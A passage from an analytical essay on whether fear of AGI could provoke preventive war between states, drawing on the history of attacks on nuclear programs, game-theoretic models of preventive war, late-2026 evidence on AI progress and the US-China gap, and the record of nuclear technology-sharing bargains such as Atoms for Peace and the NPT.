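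States are already adapting to weaker threats than AGI. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would be very hard for AI to overturn.

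These countermeasures bring their own dangers. A commentary published by LawAI warns that countries would adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their nuclear deterrent if they thought AGI was undermining it. They might, for example, hide bombs in a rival's territory or program missiles in advance so that nobody could recall them after launch. Fearon mentions both and calls the second dangerous. Deterrence could therefore survive in the long run, but accidents and false alarms could be more likely in the meantime.

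*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises the more basic doubt that people may be no better at judging whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas would be at working out how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it applies equally to every defense, so it doesn't help a government choose between policies. Fearon's argument is most convincing for AI that designs better weapons and plans better operations within the limits of known engineering.

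### The evidence at the end of 2026

The economic figures support the case for slow change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. At that rate, it takes about 33 years to double. If AI raised the rate to 20 percent, it would double in less than four. A single year's productivity has many causes, and companies may still be learning to use the models they have, but productivity in the United States, the leading AI economy, was not yet growing fast enough to frighten a rival.

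Progress in AI itself has been fast but, by some measures, steady. The best score on the research group Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many tests, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Yet in an interview published the following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help has so far only made up for the growing difficulty of further improvements. In that case, a little more help could accelerate progress.

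The clearest evidence of a sudden change comes from mathematics. An analysis published on LessWrong in early December 2026 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.) These results show that AI can make discoveries extremely quickly. But proving a theorem does not increase military power, and Ding's argument concerns what happens after a discovery.

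Cryptography is a partial exception, because a state can use a new way of breaking codes almost as soon as it has one. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used its Claude model to help factor an 896-bit number, a record for the problem that RSA encryption relies on. He warned that many organizations with large numbers of AI chips could now break 1024-bit keys, which some older systems still use. In November, Anthropic published a new attack that Claude had found on a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the American standards. Defenders could respond to both results with longer keys or better codes, but only because the researchers had published their findings, which an intelligence agency would have kept secret.

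The gap between American and Chinese models has been fairly small. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best downloadable models, which are Chinese, have lagged the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026.

Percentage estimates of the gap are less consistent. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure as 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower six months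 earlier. The sources evidently measure different things. The trend may have reversed by late November, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. The reasons included American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers.

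A lag of several months hardly seems like a reason for war, and its persistence since 2023 suggests that neither country is gaining a decisive lead. But the faster AI progresses, the larger the capability gap that a given lag represents. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If progress became three times as fast, the same lag would be a gap of about 25 points, so China could fall much further behind even if its researchers didn't slow down. These comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally.

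On the whole, the evidence suggests that economic power has shifted slowly so far. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years, because an economy would still look normal just before the kind of acceleration that countries behind in AI fear.

### When a feared shift is enough

The main reply to these arguments is Mueller's point that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government might therefore attack even if Ding and Fearon are right and no decisive shift in power was coming. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concedes that preventive conflict is unlikely only to the extent that policymakers share its conclusions.

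In the earlier illustration, attacking a nuclear-armed state became worthwhile when leaders raised two of their estimates from 50 to 90 percent, even though the technology had not changed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a milder version of this effect in a series of RAND exercises about the American response to AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to develop it recommended a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. These recommendations are only weak evidence of what presidents would do, but they show how directly the choice depends on beliefs about speed.

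Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such beliefs would lead to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's AI program. Bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing so.

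Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to worry. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. American leaders already describe AI as a contest with a single winner, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, without attacking each other's homelands.

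Their other worry, that states will misjudge their relative strength, applies even without a large shift in power. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two states could look at the same models and each conclude that it would win a war. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had secretly compromised its systems. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and slow progress would not remove it.

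Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the RAND findings create a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who fully understood how powerful AI might become would be more likely to consider a preventive attack, but not telling them seems crazy. If they found out only when a rival was about to build AGI, they would have the least time to consider alternatives to force.

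## How often states have attacked to stop a rival's rise

States have often had the chance to attack a rival before it became much stronger, most clearly when the rival was trying to build nuclear weapons. They have seriously considered attacking many times but seldom done it. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, President Truman wrote himself a note: "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin." But he did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from developing its own bomb, which it tested three years later. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) use this puzzle to ask when an expected power shift leads to war.

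### What counts as an attack

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times between 1941 and the early 2010s. Most of these attacks came during ongoing wars. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Some of these attacks had little to do with preventing a power shift. For example, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets.

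Outside such wars, Fuhrmann finds only a few bombings. Israel made surprise raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States fired missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993.

The list of attacks that governments planned but never carried out is longer. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, and in 1994 American officials were prepared to risk a war over North Korea's nuclear program.

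A broader count, published in Lawfare, found 70 attacks on nuclear programs since 1942. Assassinations were the most common, followed by airstrikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and drone strikes. Seven of the 70 came in the roughly two years after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, more than in any earlier two-year period. Unlike open bombing in peacetime, then, killing scientists and sabotaging equipment are not rare. This fits the expectation that attacks on AI would start with covert methods.

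### Who attacks whom

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. Their statistical analysis found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two states had previously fought a violent conflict, when the other state's government was highly autocratic, and when their foreign-policy interests differed.

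The estimated effect of earlier violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A later reproduction using the original data and code obtained the same figures. If there were no effect, an estimate this large would occur about 0.5 percent of the time. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect could be modest or very large. There have been too few attacks to measure it more precisely.

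These findings matter for AI because they suggest that attacks depend more on hostility than on the size of the power shift. Britain's first nuclear bomb made it much stronger, but Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked an ally to prevent it. Algeria was far from friendly to Israel and may have wanted a bomb, but Israel did not attack its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. An expected power shift seems to cause an attack only when a state also expects its rival to use the new power against it.

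More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attacks. Yet Fuhrmann's later survey describes governments that held back for these reasons. Indian officials feared that the world would condemn them for bombing Kahuta, and American officials thought the military consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. The discrepancy may arise partly because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied serious consideration of attacks as well as actual strikes. A government that planned an attack but abandoned it for fear of retaliation counts as having considered one, even though it was deterred.

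*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) tested the wider theory on war in general. The theory depends on what leaders expect, but most earlier studies could measure only the power that states already had. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast each state's power, and used it to estimate the state's future chance of winning a war against each rival. The more that chance was expected to rise, the more likely the rival was to start a war against the state.

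This directly supports the theory, although a statistical forecast is only a stand-in for what leaders believed. A model fitted to past changes in power would also miss a sudden change caused by a new technology, which is the kind of change that people worried about AI have in mind.

In most of the nuclear cases, the state considering an attack was the stronger one. Israel could easily outfight Iraq in the air, and the United States was far stronger than China in 1963. *Unfair Fights*, an article on nuclear programs and preventive conflict, explains this pattern with a theory in which the stronger state is more likely to attack when the initial gap in power is larger. The theory implies that the moment when a rising state catches up is not especially dangerous, whereas power transition theory treats it as the most dangerous.

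The nuclear record is therefore better evidence about a leader attacking a laggard to stay ahead than about a laggard attacking a leader. A few laggards have considered or attempted such an attack. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Libya looked for partners to attack it after 1981, but neither went ahead. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it.

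In Bas and Coe's oldest example, the attackers were also ahead of their rivals. In the early nineteenth century, Maori tribes in northern New Zealand bought muskets from European traders and began raiding tribes to the south that had none. The wars lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, killed or displaced so many people that the Maori population fell by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe argue that the armed tribes attacked because they knew the others would soon get muskets too. But tribes that only wanted land and captives would have acted in much the same way, so it is hard to tell which motive led to the attacks.

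### When the rival's program is hard to see

A state must weigh the size of a power shift against the cost of preventing it. The appendix to *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) gives the exact conditions. One state, the target, can pay k to arm itself. If it succeeds, its expected gain from a war rises from w(0) to w(1). This increase comes in the next period, so it is worth δ[w(1) − w(0)] today, where δ is the value of next period's benefits relative to the same benefits now.

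If this gain is smaller than k, the target has no reason to arm. If it is smaller than the cost of a preventive war, the other state would rather live with an armed rival than attack it. War is possible only when the gain is larger than both, and whether war occurs then depends on how well the other state can see what the target is doing.

Suppose that the target would spend 0.05 to arm and gain 0.4 from its rival by doing so, and that the rival would lose 0.1 by fighting a preventive war. If the rival detects arming nine times in ten and always attacks when it does, the target gains only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on average from arming. This is less than the 0.05 it would spend, so the target doesn't arm and the rival doesn't attack.

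If the rival detects a program only half the time, arming gains the target 0.2 on average, so it is worth trying. The rival therefore can't rely on attacking only when it has evidence. But if it always attacked without evidence, the target would stop arming and the wars would be pointless. In a simplified version of the game, the target ends up arming 40 percent of the time, and a rival that has seen no evidence attacks 75 percent of the time.

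When the rival sees no evidence of a hidden program, there is only a 25 percent chance that one exists, so three out of four attacks made without evidence hit a state that isn't arming. This share rises when the rival loses less from war. If its loss were only 0.04, it would be willing to attack over a 10 percent chance of a hidden program, and nine out of ten attacks made without evidence would be mistaken. Monteiro also concludes that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely its victims are to be innocent.

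The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern. The invaders suspected a revived nuclear program but found none. A state would need even less evidence to consider a cheap, deniable cyberattack on a rival's AI laboratory worthwhile.

### Why states wait, and sometimes wait too long

A state that knows about a rival's program must still decide when to attack. In Bas and Coe's model, one state has a new military technology, and its rival has some chance of acquiring it in each period. The rival can make concessions to avoid an attack, but the commitment problem limits what it can credibly promise. War is possible only if losing the monopoly would shift the odds of victory by more than the two sides' combined cost of war. Even then, whether war occurs depends on how soon the rival is likely to acquire the technology.

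Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning a war while it has a monopoly on the technology and a 50 percent chance once its rival acquires it. The states divide a benefit of 1 each year, a war costs each of them 0.1 a year from then on, and a benefit next year is worth 0.9 times as much as one now. Fighting during the monopoly is worth 7 to the leader. If the leader waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole benefit each year until the rival acquires the technology, after which the leader keeps 0.6 a year.

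| Rival's chance of acquiring the technology each year | Fighting now | Never attacking | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 8.8 | Wait |
| 20% | 7 | 7.4 | Wait |
| 50% | 7 | 6.7 | Attack |

The leader attacks if the rival's yearly chance of getting the technology is above one third. In practice this chance usually grows as a program advances. If it were 5 percent in the first year, then 10, then 20, then 50, the leader would do best to take the concessions for three years and attack in the fourth. But by then there is a 32 percent chance that the rival already has the technology. Some of the great power shifts that nobody fought to stop may have been peaceful only because the rising state happened to succeed before the leader would have attacked.

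The rival should therefore hide its progress even if everyone knows its program exists. A leading state that can watch every step can wait to attack until it is certain the rival's next step will bring success. If it can only guess, the danger may never seem urgent enough for it to attack.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, used intelligence estimates of nuclear programs to test whether preventive attacks are more likely when a program seems close to success. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports the results from a data set of 219 cases. In peacetime, a preventive attack followed in about 6 percent of cases where success was estimated to be less than four years away, and in 1.9 percent where it was estimated to be further off. States were more than fourteen times as likely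 to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

Timing therefore matters a great deal to whether governments consider attacking. But even when they believed a rival was less than four years from a bomb, they held back about 94 percent of the time.

In this theory, a government that can better monitor how far its rival still has to go is less likely to attack by mistake, but it may also relax and let the rival succeed. Inspections of AI data centers could similarly prevent attacks while making it easier for a laggard to catch up.

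War can also come before either side has the technology, if both know what it will do and one expects the other to benefit more. Bas and Coe suggest the Six-Day War of 1967 as an example. On one account, which many historians dispute, Israel attacked Egypt partly because it feared that Egypt was about to bomb Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. Both countries had seen what nuclear weapons did for other states. Bas and Coe expect such early wars to be rare when nobody knows what the next technology will do, because most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. This is a reason to worry less about an early war over AI at present, but it would weaken if a demonstration made it obvious how much AI could shift the balance of power.

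### The Soviet Union and China

American officials knew in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, but not how far it had got. The intelligence agencies thought the first test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. They had little information and did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the American program, and some believed that the United States controlled the supply of uranium and other fissile material. Officials feared that a Soviet bomb would leave Western Europe exposed and the United States open to a devastating surprise attack. In 1946 the United States had proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

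Historians usually explain the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb by how difficult the war would have been. The United States had sent most of its army home, had few bombs, and did not know where to aim them. Others stress that Americans would have found an unprovoked attack immoral. Bas and Coe reply that the United States could have been ready for war if it had wanted to be. After the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, it rebuilt its forces in about two years. They think it had put off both the war and the preparations because it expected to have more time. They accept that they can't tell from their model which explanation is right, since a government that found war too difficult and one that was merely waiting would have behaved alike until 1949.

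Letting the Soviet Union get the bomb had harmful consequences. Bas and Coe point out that the Soviet Union became much more aggressive once it had the bomb, and in 1950 it approved and supplied North Korea's invasion of the South. But the superpowers never fought each other directly, and a preventive war would probably have killed millions of people.

American intelligence on China was better, so the decision not to attack is harder to attribute to surprise. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann reports that Kennedy's officials considered using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them, but decided the military drawbacks were too great. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

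Nuclear weapons may also have shifted power less than rivals feared. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that states with nuclear weapons were no better than others at forcing opponents to give way. The weapons protect their owners very well but are poor tools for blackmail. If a future AI also helped states defend themselves more than coerce others, a preventive attack would risk serious losses to prevent a limited danger.

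### Iraq and Iran

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 is the best-known preventive strike. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and international inspectors were monitoring it, but Israel did not trust the inspections. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. Iranian jets had tried to destroy the reactor in 1980 but did only minor damage.

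The Israeli raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had only one such critical facility, which made the military task simple. Fuhrmann sees evidence that strikes like this one have delayed nuclear programs. But according to an analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center, the raid set off a far more determined Iraqi effort to build a bomb, which was close to success when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. The raid may have delayed Iraq's program by some years but still left Israel facing a more dangerous one.

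Iran learned to spread its nuclear program across several sites. Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy, and argued that this made success much less likely than in Iraq or Syria. Israel still attacked, bombing Iranian nuclear facilities from the night of June 12, 2025, and targeting nuclear scientists and military commanders. Israel's armed forces called the operation preemptive, although The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* notes that Prime Minister Netanyahu's speech came closer to claiming preventive self-defense. The United States, which had been negotiating with Iran over limits on its program, bombed three of the sites later that month.

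The United States and Israel attacked despite disagreeing about the danger. American intelligence agencies had judged a few months earlier that Iran was not building a weapon, while Israel said that time was running out. As with Osirak, the attack delayed the program, by a few months to about two years according to early American estimates, but it could not remove what Iranian scientists had learned. Whether it also strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb will matter more in the long run than the damage to the buildings.

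All three of Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions held for Iraq and Iran, but they also held when the United States chose not to attack China. The clearest difference is that neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons or rely on a protector willing to fight a major war for it.

### How AI differs as a target

The United States and China, the leading AI states, both have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes several governments that considered attacking a nuclear-armed state's facilities, as the Soviet Union did with China's in 1969. The only attack he records is Iraq's failed wartime strike on Dimona. Past attacks on states without nuclear weapons are therefore weak evidence of how often the United States or China would openly attack the other.

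A nuclear program also has a recognizable endpoint. Even a badly informed government can estimate when its rival will test a bomb, and Bas and Coe's evidence suggests that governments act on such estimates. AI has no such endpoint, so a state that is behind might keep waiting for a clearer sign and never attack. Or it might attack on little evidence, as in Debs and Monteiro's game, because it could always suspect its rival of hiding a more advanced model.

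Destroying a reactor stops it from producing plutonium, but a developer can keep copies of a model's weights in many places. An attacker would have to destroy enough computing power to stop the developer from using or improving those copies. Delaney thinks this is possible today. For governments that want such attacks to remain a credible but limited threat, Delaney suggests they could build data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and keep the centers' cybersecurity somewhat below the highest level. A government that feared attack would do the opposite, and each data center it moved or protected would make the comparison with nuclear reactors less apt.

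Private ownership gives a data center less protection from attack than it might seem to. The Osirak and Bushehr reactors were both officially civilian, and both were attacked. But businesses in many countries may depend on a large commercial data center, so destroying it would anger governments that had no part in the dispute.

Iran reportedly struck data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Such strikes show that a regional power can reach the large, fixed buildings on which AI depends, but not that the attacker wanted to prevent a power shift. A state in conflict with its neighbors might hit their data centers to damage their economies or punish their allies, much as Iraq hit Bushehr. A preventive motive would be more plausible if the attacker had chosen sites where developers train advanced models and passed over easier targets of equal economic value.

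### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be governments' own assessments of rival AI programs. Historians could explain American restraint in the 1940s only after they had seen the estimates that pointed to a Soviet bomb in 1953. Equivalent documents on AI would show whether Chinese or American intelligence agencies expect the other side to gain a decisive advantage, when, and whether they think it would use that advantage to attack them. They would also show whether anyone has planned sabotage and what evidence would trigger it.

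Most such documents will stay secret for decades, but some signs may appear sooner. If Bas and Coe are right, we should expect officials to discuss sabotage more seriously as they come to believe a rival will succeed sooner, even if relations between the two countries have not changed. If hostility matters more, as Fuhrmann and Kreps's results suggest, we should expect such discussion to follow crises over Taiwan or elsewhere more closely than the release of new models. If a government became convinced that its rival was months from a decisive advantage and still did nothing, that would be strong evidence that the fear of preventive attack is misplaced.

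## Whether sharing nuclear technology restrained or armed its recipients

Governments that feared the spread of nuclear weapons offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint much more often than they bombed reactors. These offers are the closest precedent for a technology-sharing bargain over AI, and political scientists still disagree about whether they limited the spread of nuclear weapons or contributed to it.

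### Two early offers

Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and reactors produce plutonium as they run. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study of March 1946, which concluded that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy needed the same industry and technology. The report expressed doubt that inspectors alone could keep the two apart. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the most dangerous plants, and that countries run only the safer ones.

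In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs once the controls were working. Baruch added a provision that no great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs before the details of inspection were worked out. It also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners control its nuclear industry. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

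Whichever country acted first would have had to trust the other. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its research while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union had its own bomb project and spies inside the American one, so in Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, it was a laggard with too good a chance of catching up to accept a deal.

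By December 1953, when President Eisenhower made his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations, the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. His proposal led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957. The United States also agreed to supply dozens of countries with research reactors and train their scientists.

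Atoms for Peace asked much less of countries than the Baruch Plan had. Recipients promised to use what they received peacefully, and many accepted inspections of it, but they could still build a bomb by other means. Even the promise of peaceful use could be weak. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. In 1974 India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

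### What the non-nuclear states demanded

According to Gibbons (2021), Ireland and other countries had been asking for a non-proliferation agreement since the 1950s, and the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1960s. By the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to any state that lacked them. The ban would have protected the superpowers' position but offered other countries little in return.

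According to *The IAEA Solution*, non-aligned countries and the superpowers' own allies then objected to a permanent division between states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not. The superpowers could not ignore them, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years. From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the draft treaty to meet some of the objections.

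Article III of the final treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but the inspections must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information." The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate on disarmament. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, and it came into force in 1970.

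Article IV doesn't say which technology a supplier must share, or at what price, so countries have argued about what it covers. Indonesia and Vietnam think it gives them a right to enrich uranium and to extract plutonium from used fuel, according to oiip's *Atoms for ASEAN*. The United States has tried to persuade some countries not to use any such right. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes agreements in which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan gave up making nuclear fuel in return for American cooperation. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggested "buying out" allies' sensitive programs with packages of political, economic and military aid.

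When the IAEA's board restricted technical aid to Iran, countries including Cuba, Indonesia and Syria complained that the board was using the aid as a political tool. Western diplomats replied that the agency couldn't support projects that might lead to weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. If an AI treaty promised "access to the benefits of AI", countries would have the same argument over whether those benefits included model weights.

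The treaty also lets a member leave on three months' notice. Ford, writing in the Fletcher Forum, points out that no binding rule requires a state that leaves to return the technology it received. In 2009 the UN Security Council only encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to ask for it back.

### Whether the treaty was a bargain

Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not really a trade of civilian technology for restraint. In his account, the United States did not commit itself in 1968 to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to help some states that stayed outside the treaty. The IAEA also continued to help states outside the treaty. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists technical aid that the IAEA gave them between 1997 and 2007.

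Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian technology was essential to getting the treaty accepted, whatever the United States privately intended. Swango himself records that non-aligned states and allies said they couldn't join without getting something in exchange. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the treaty as offering rewards to states that gave up nuclear weapons.

The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Non-nuclear states did bargain for Article IV, but a state that could get reactors without joining the treaty had little reason to join for them. Access to reactors depended more on joining after India's 1974 nuclear test, when most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements, according to *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019). In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear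 facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most exporting countries belong, adopted a similar rule in 1992.

Gibbons's case studies of governments deciding whether to join the treaty suggest that the offer of technology helped persuade some of them. Her later book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, covers Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, according to the Arms Control Association's review. Such evidence can show why a state signed, but not whether it would otherwise have built a bomb.

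Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in the treaty negotiations. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to a bomb, and most other states accepted the treaty because they were not too close. But the states closest to a bomb were the hardest to persuade. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992.

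### What happened to countries that received help

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This held even for help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded, partly from the histories of India and Pakistan, that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof."

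Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a more dangerous kind of help, which he called sensitive assistance. A country received it if another state helped it design or build a nuclear weapon, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant that could make such material. Ordinary power reactors and scientific exchanges did not count. He followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found twelve that had received it.

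Kroenig found that a country that had received sensitive nuclear help was about eight times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons in a given year as one that had not, after controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programs, recipients were more than four times as likely to acquire the bomb. These estimates are very uncertain because only nine countries did so in this period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Calculated from Kroenig's figures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 2 to 28 times.

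His cases also show how recipients become suppliers. The Soviet Union helped China build enrichment and plutonium plants from 1958 to 1960. China gave Pakistan enriched uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Soviet Union had wanted to strengthen an ally against the United States, but its technology later contributed to programs it did not control.

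*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) found that since 1972, states receiving technical help from the IAEA with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, had been more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This complicates proposals to copy the IAEA for AI, because the pattern appeared even though the agency also inspects the countries it helps.

Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion about power stations. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited power reactors, finished or not, without pursuing nuclear weapons. Only five countries began a nuclear energy program and later a weapons program, and of these only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons program began. In data on all countries from 1954 to 2000, those with energy programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

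This doesn't refute Fuhrmann or Kroenig. Fuhrmann's agreements include the training and small research reactors that often come long before a power station, and Kroenig deliberately left power reactors out. Together, the three studies suggest that help is more dangerous the closer it comes to the steps needed for a bomb, although Fuhrmann would add that no help is entirely safe.

### How help can raise capacity and lower ambition

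Civilian nuclear aid trains engineers and supplies equipment, which can make a country more likely to succeed if it tries to build a bomb. But a treaty that comes with the aid can make the country less likely to try. Stafford and Trager note that Fuhrmann himself found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the chance of starting a weapons program.

Suppose that, without aid, a country has a 30 percent chance of starting a program and a program has a 20 percent chance of success. Suppose also that aid doubles the chance of success.

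| Arrangement | Chance the country tries | Chance it succeeds if it tries | Chance it gets the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid and no treaty | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Aid without a treaty | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Aid with a weak treaty | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Aid with a strong treaty | 10% | 40% | 4% |

In this example, the treaty has to more than halve the chance of trying to make up for the aid that comes with it.

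Miller gives two reasons why an energy program may discourage a country from trying to build nuclear weapons. First, reactors and foreign purchases attract spies and inspectors, who may also discover a weapons program. Second, a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose from sanctions. 31 countries have working nuclear energy programs, but only twelve countries make the kind of fuel that most power reactors use, so most countries with these programs depend on foreign suppliers.

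Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation can also seriously hamper a developing country's efforts to build weapons capacity. In his case study of Yugoslavia, contact with foreign laboratories gave scientists more independence from the government and more opportunity to leave. But aid can increase a country's desire for a bomb by creating a nuclear bureaucracy that wants bigger projects.

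These effects are hard to separate from countries' original intentions. Governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for reactors, which would make aid look more dangerous than it is. The treaty would look more effective than it is, because countries that don't want a bomb give up nothing by joining. Kroenig tried to reduce the first problem by comparing recipients with otherwise similar countries, and found an even larger effect. But he could match countries only on things he could measure, such as wealth and rivalries, not on how much their leaders wanted a bomb.

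### Paying a state not to build

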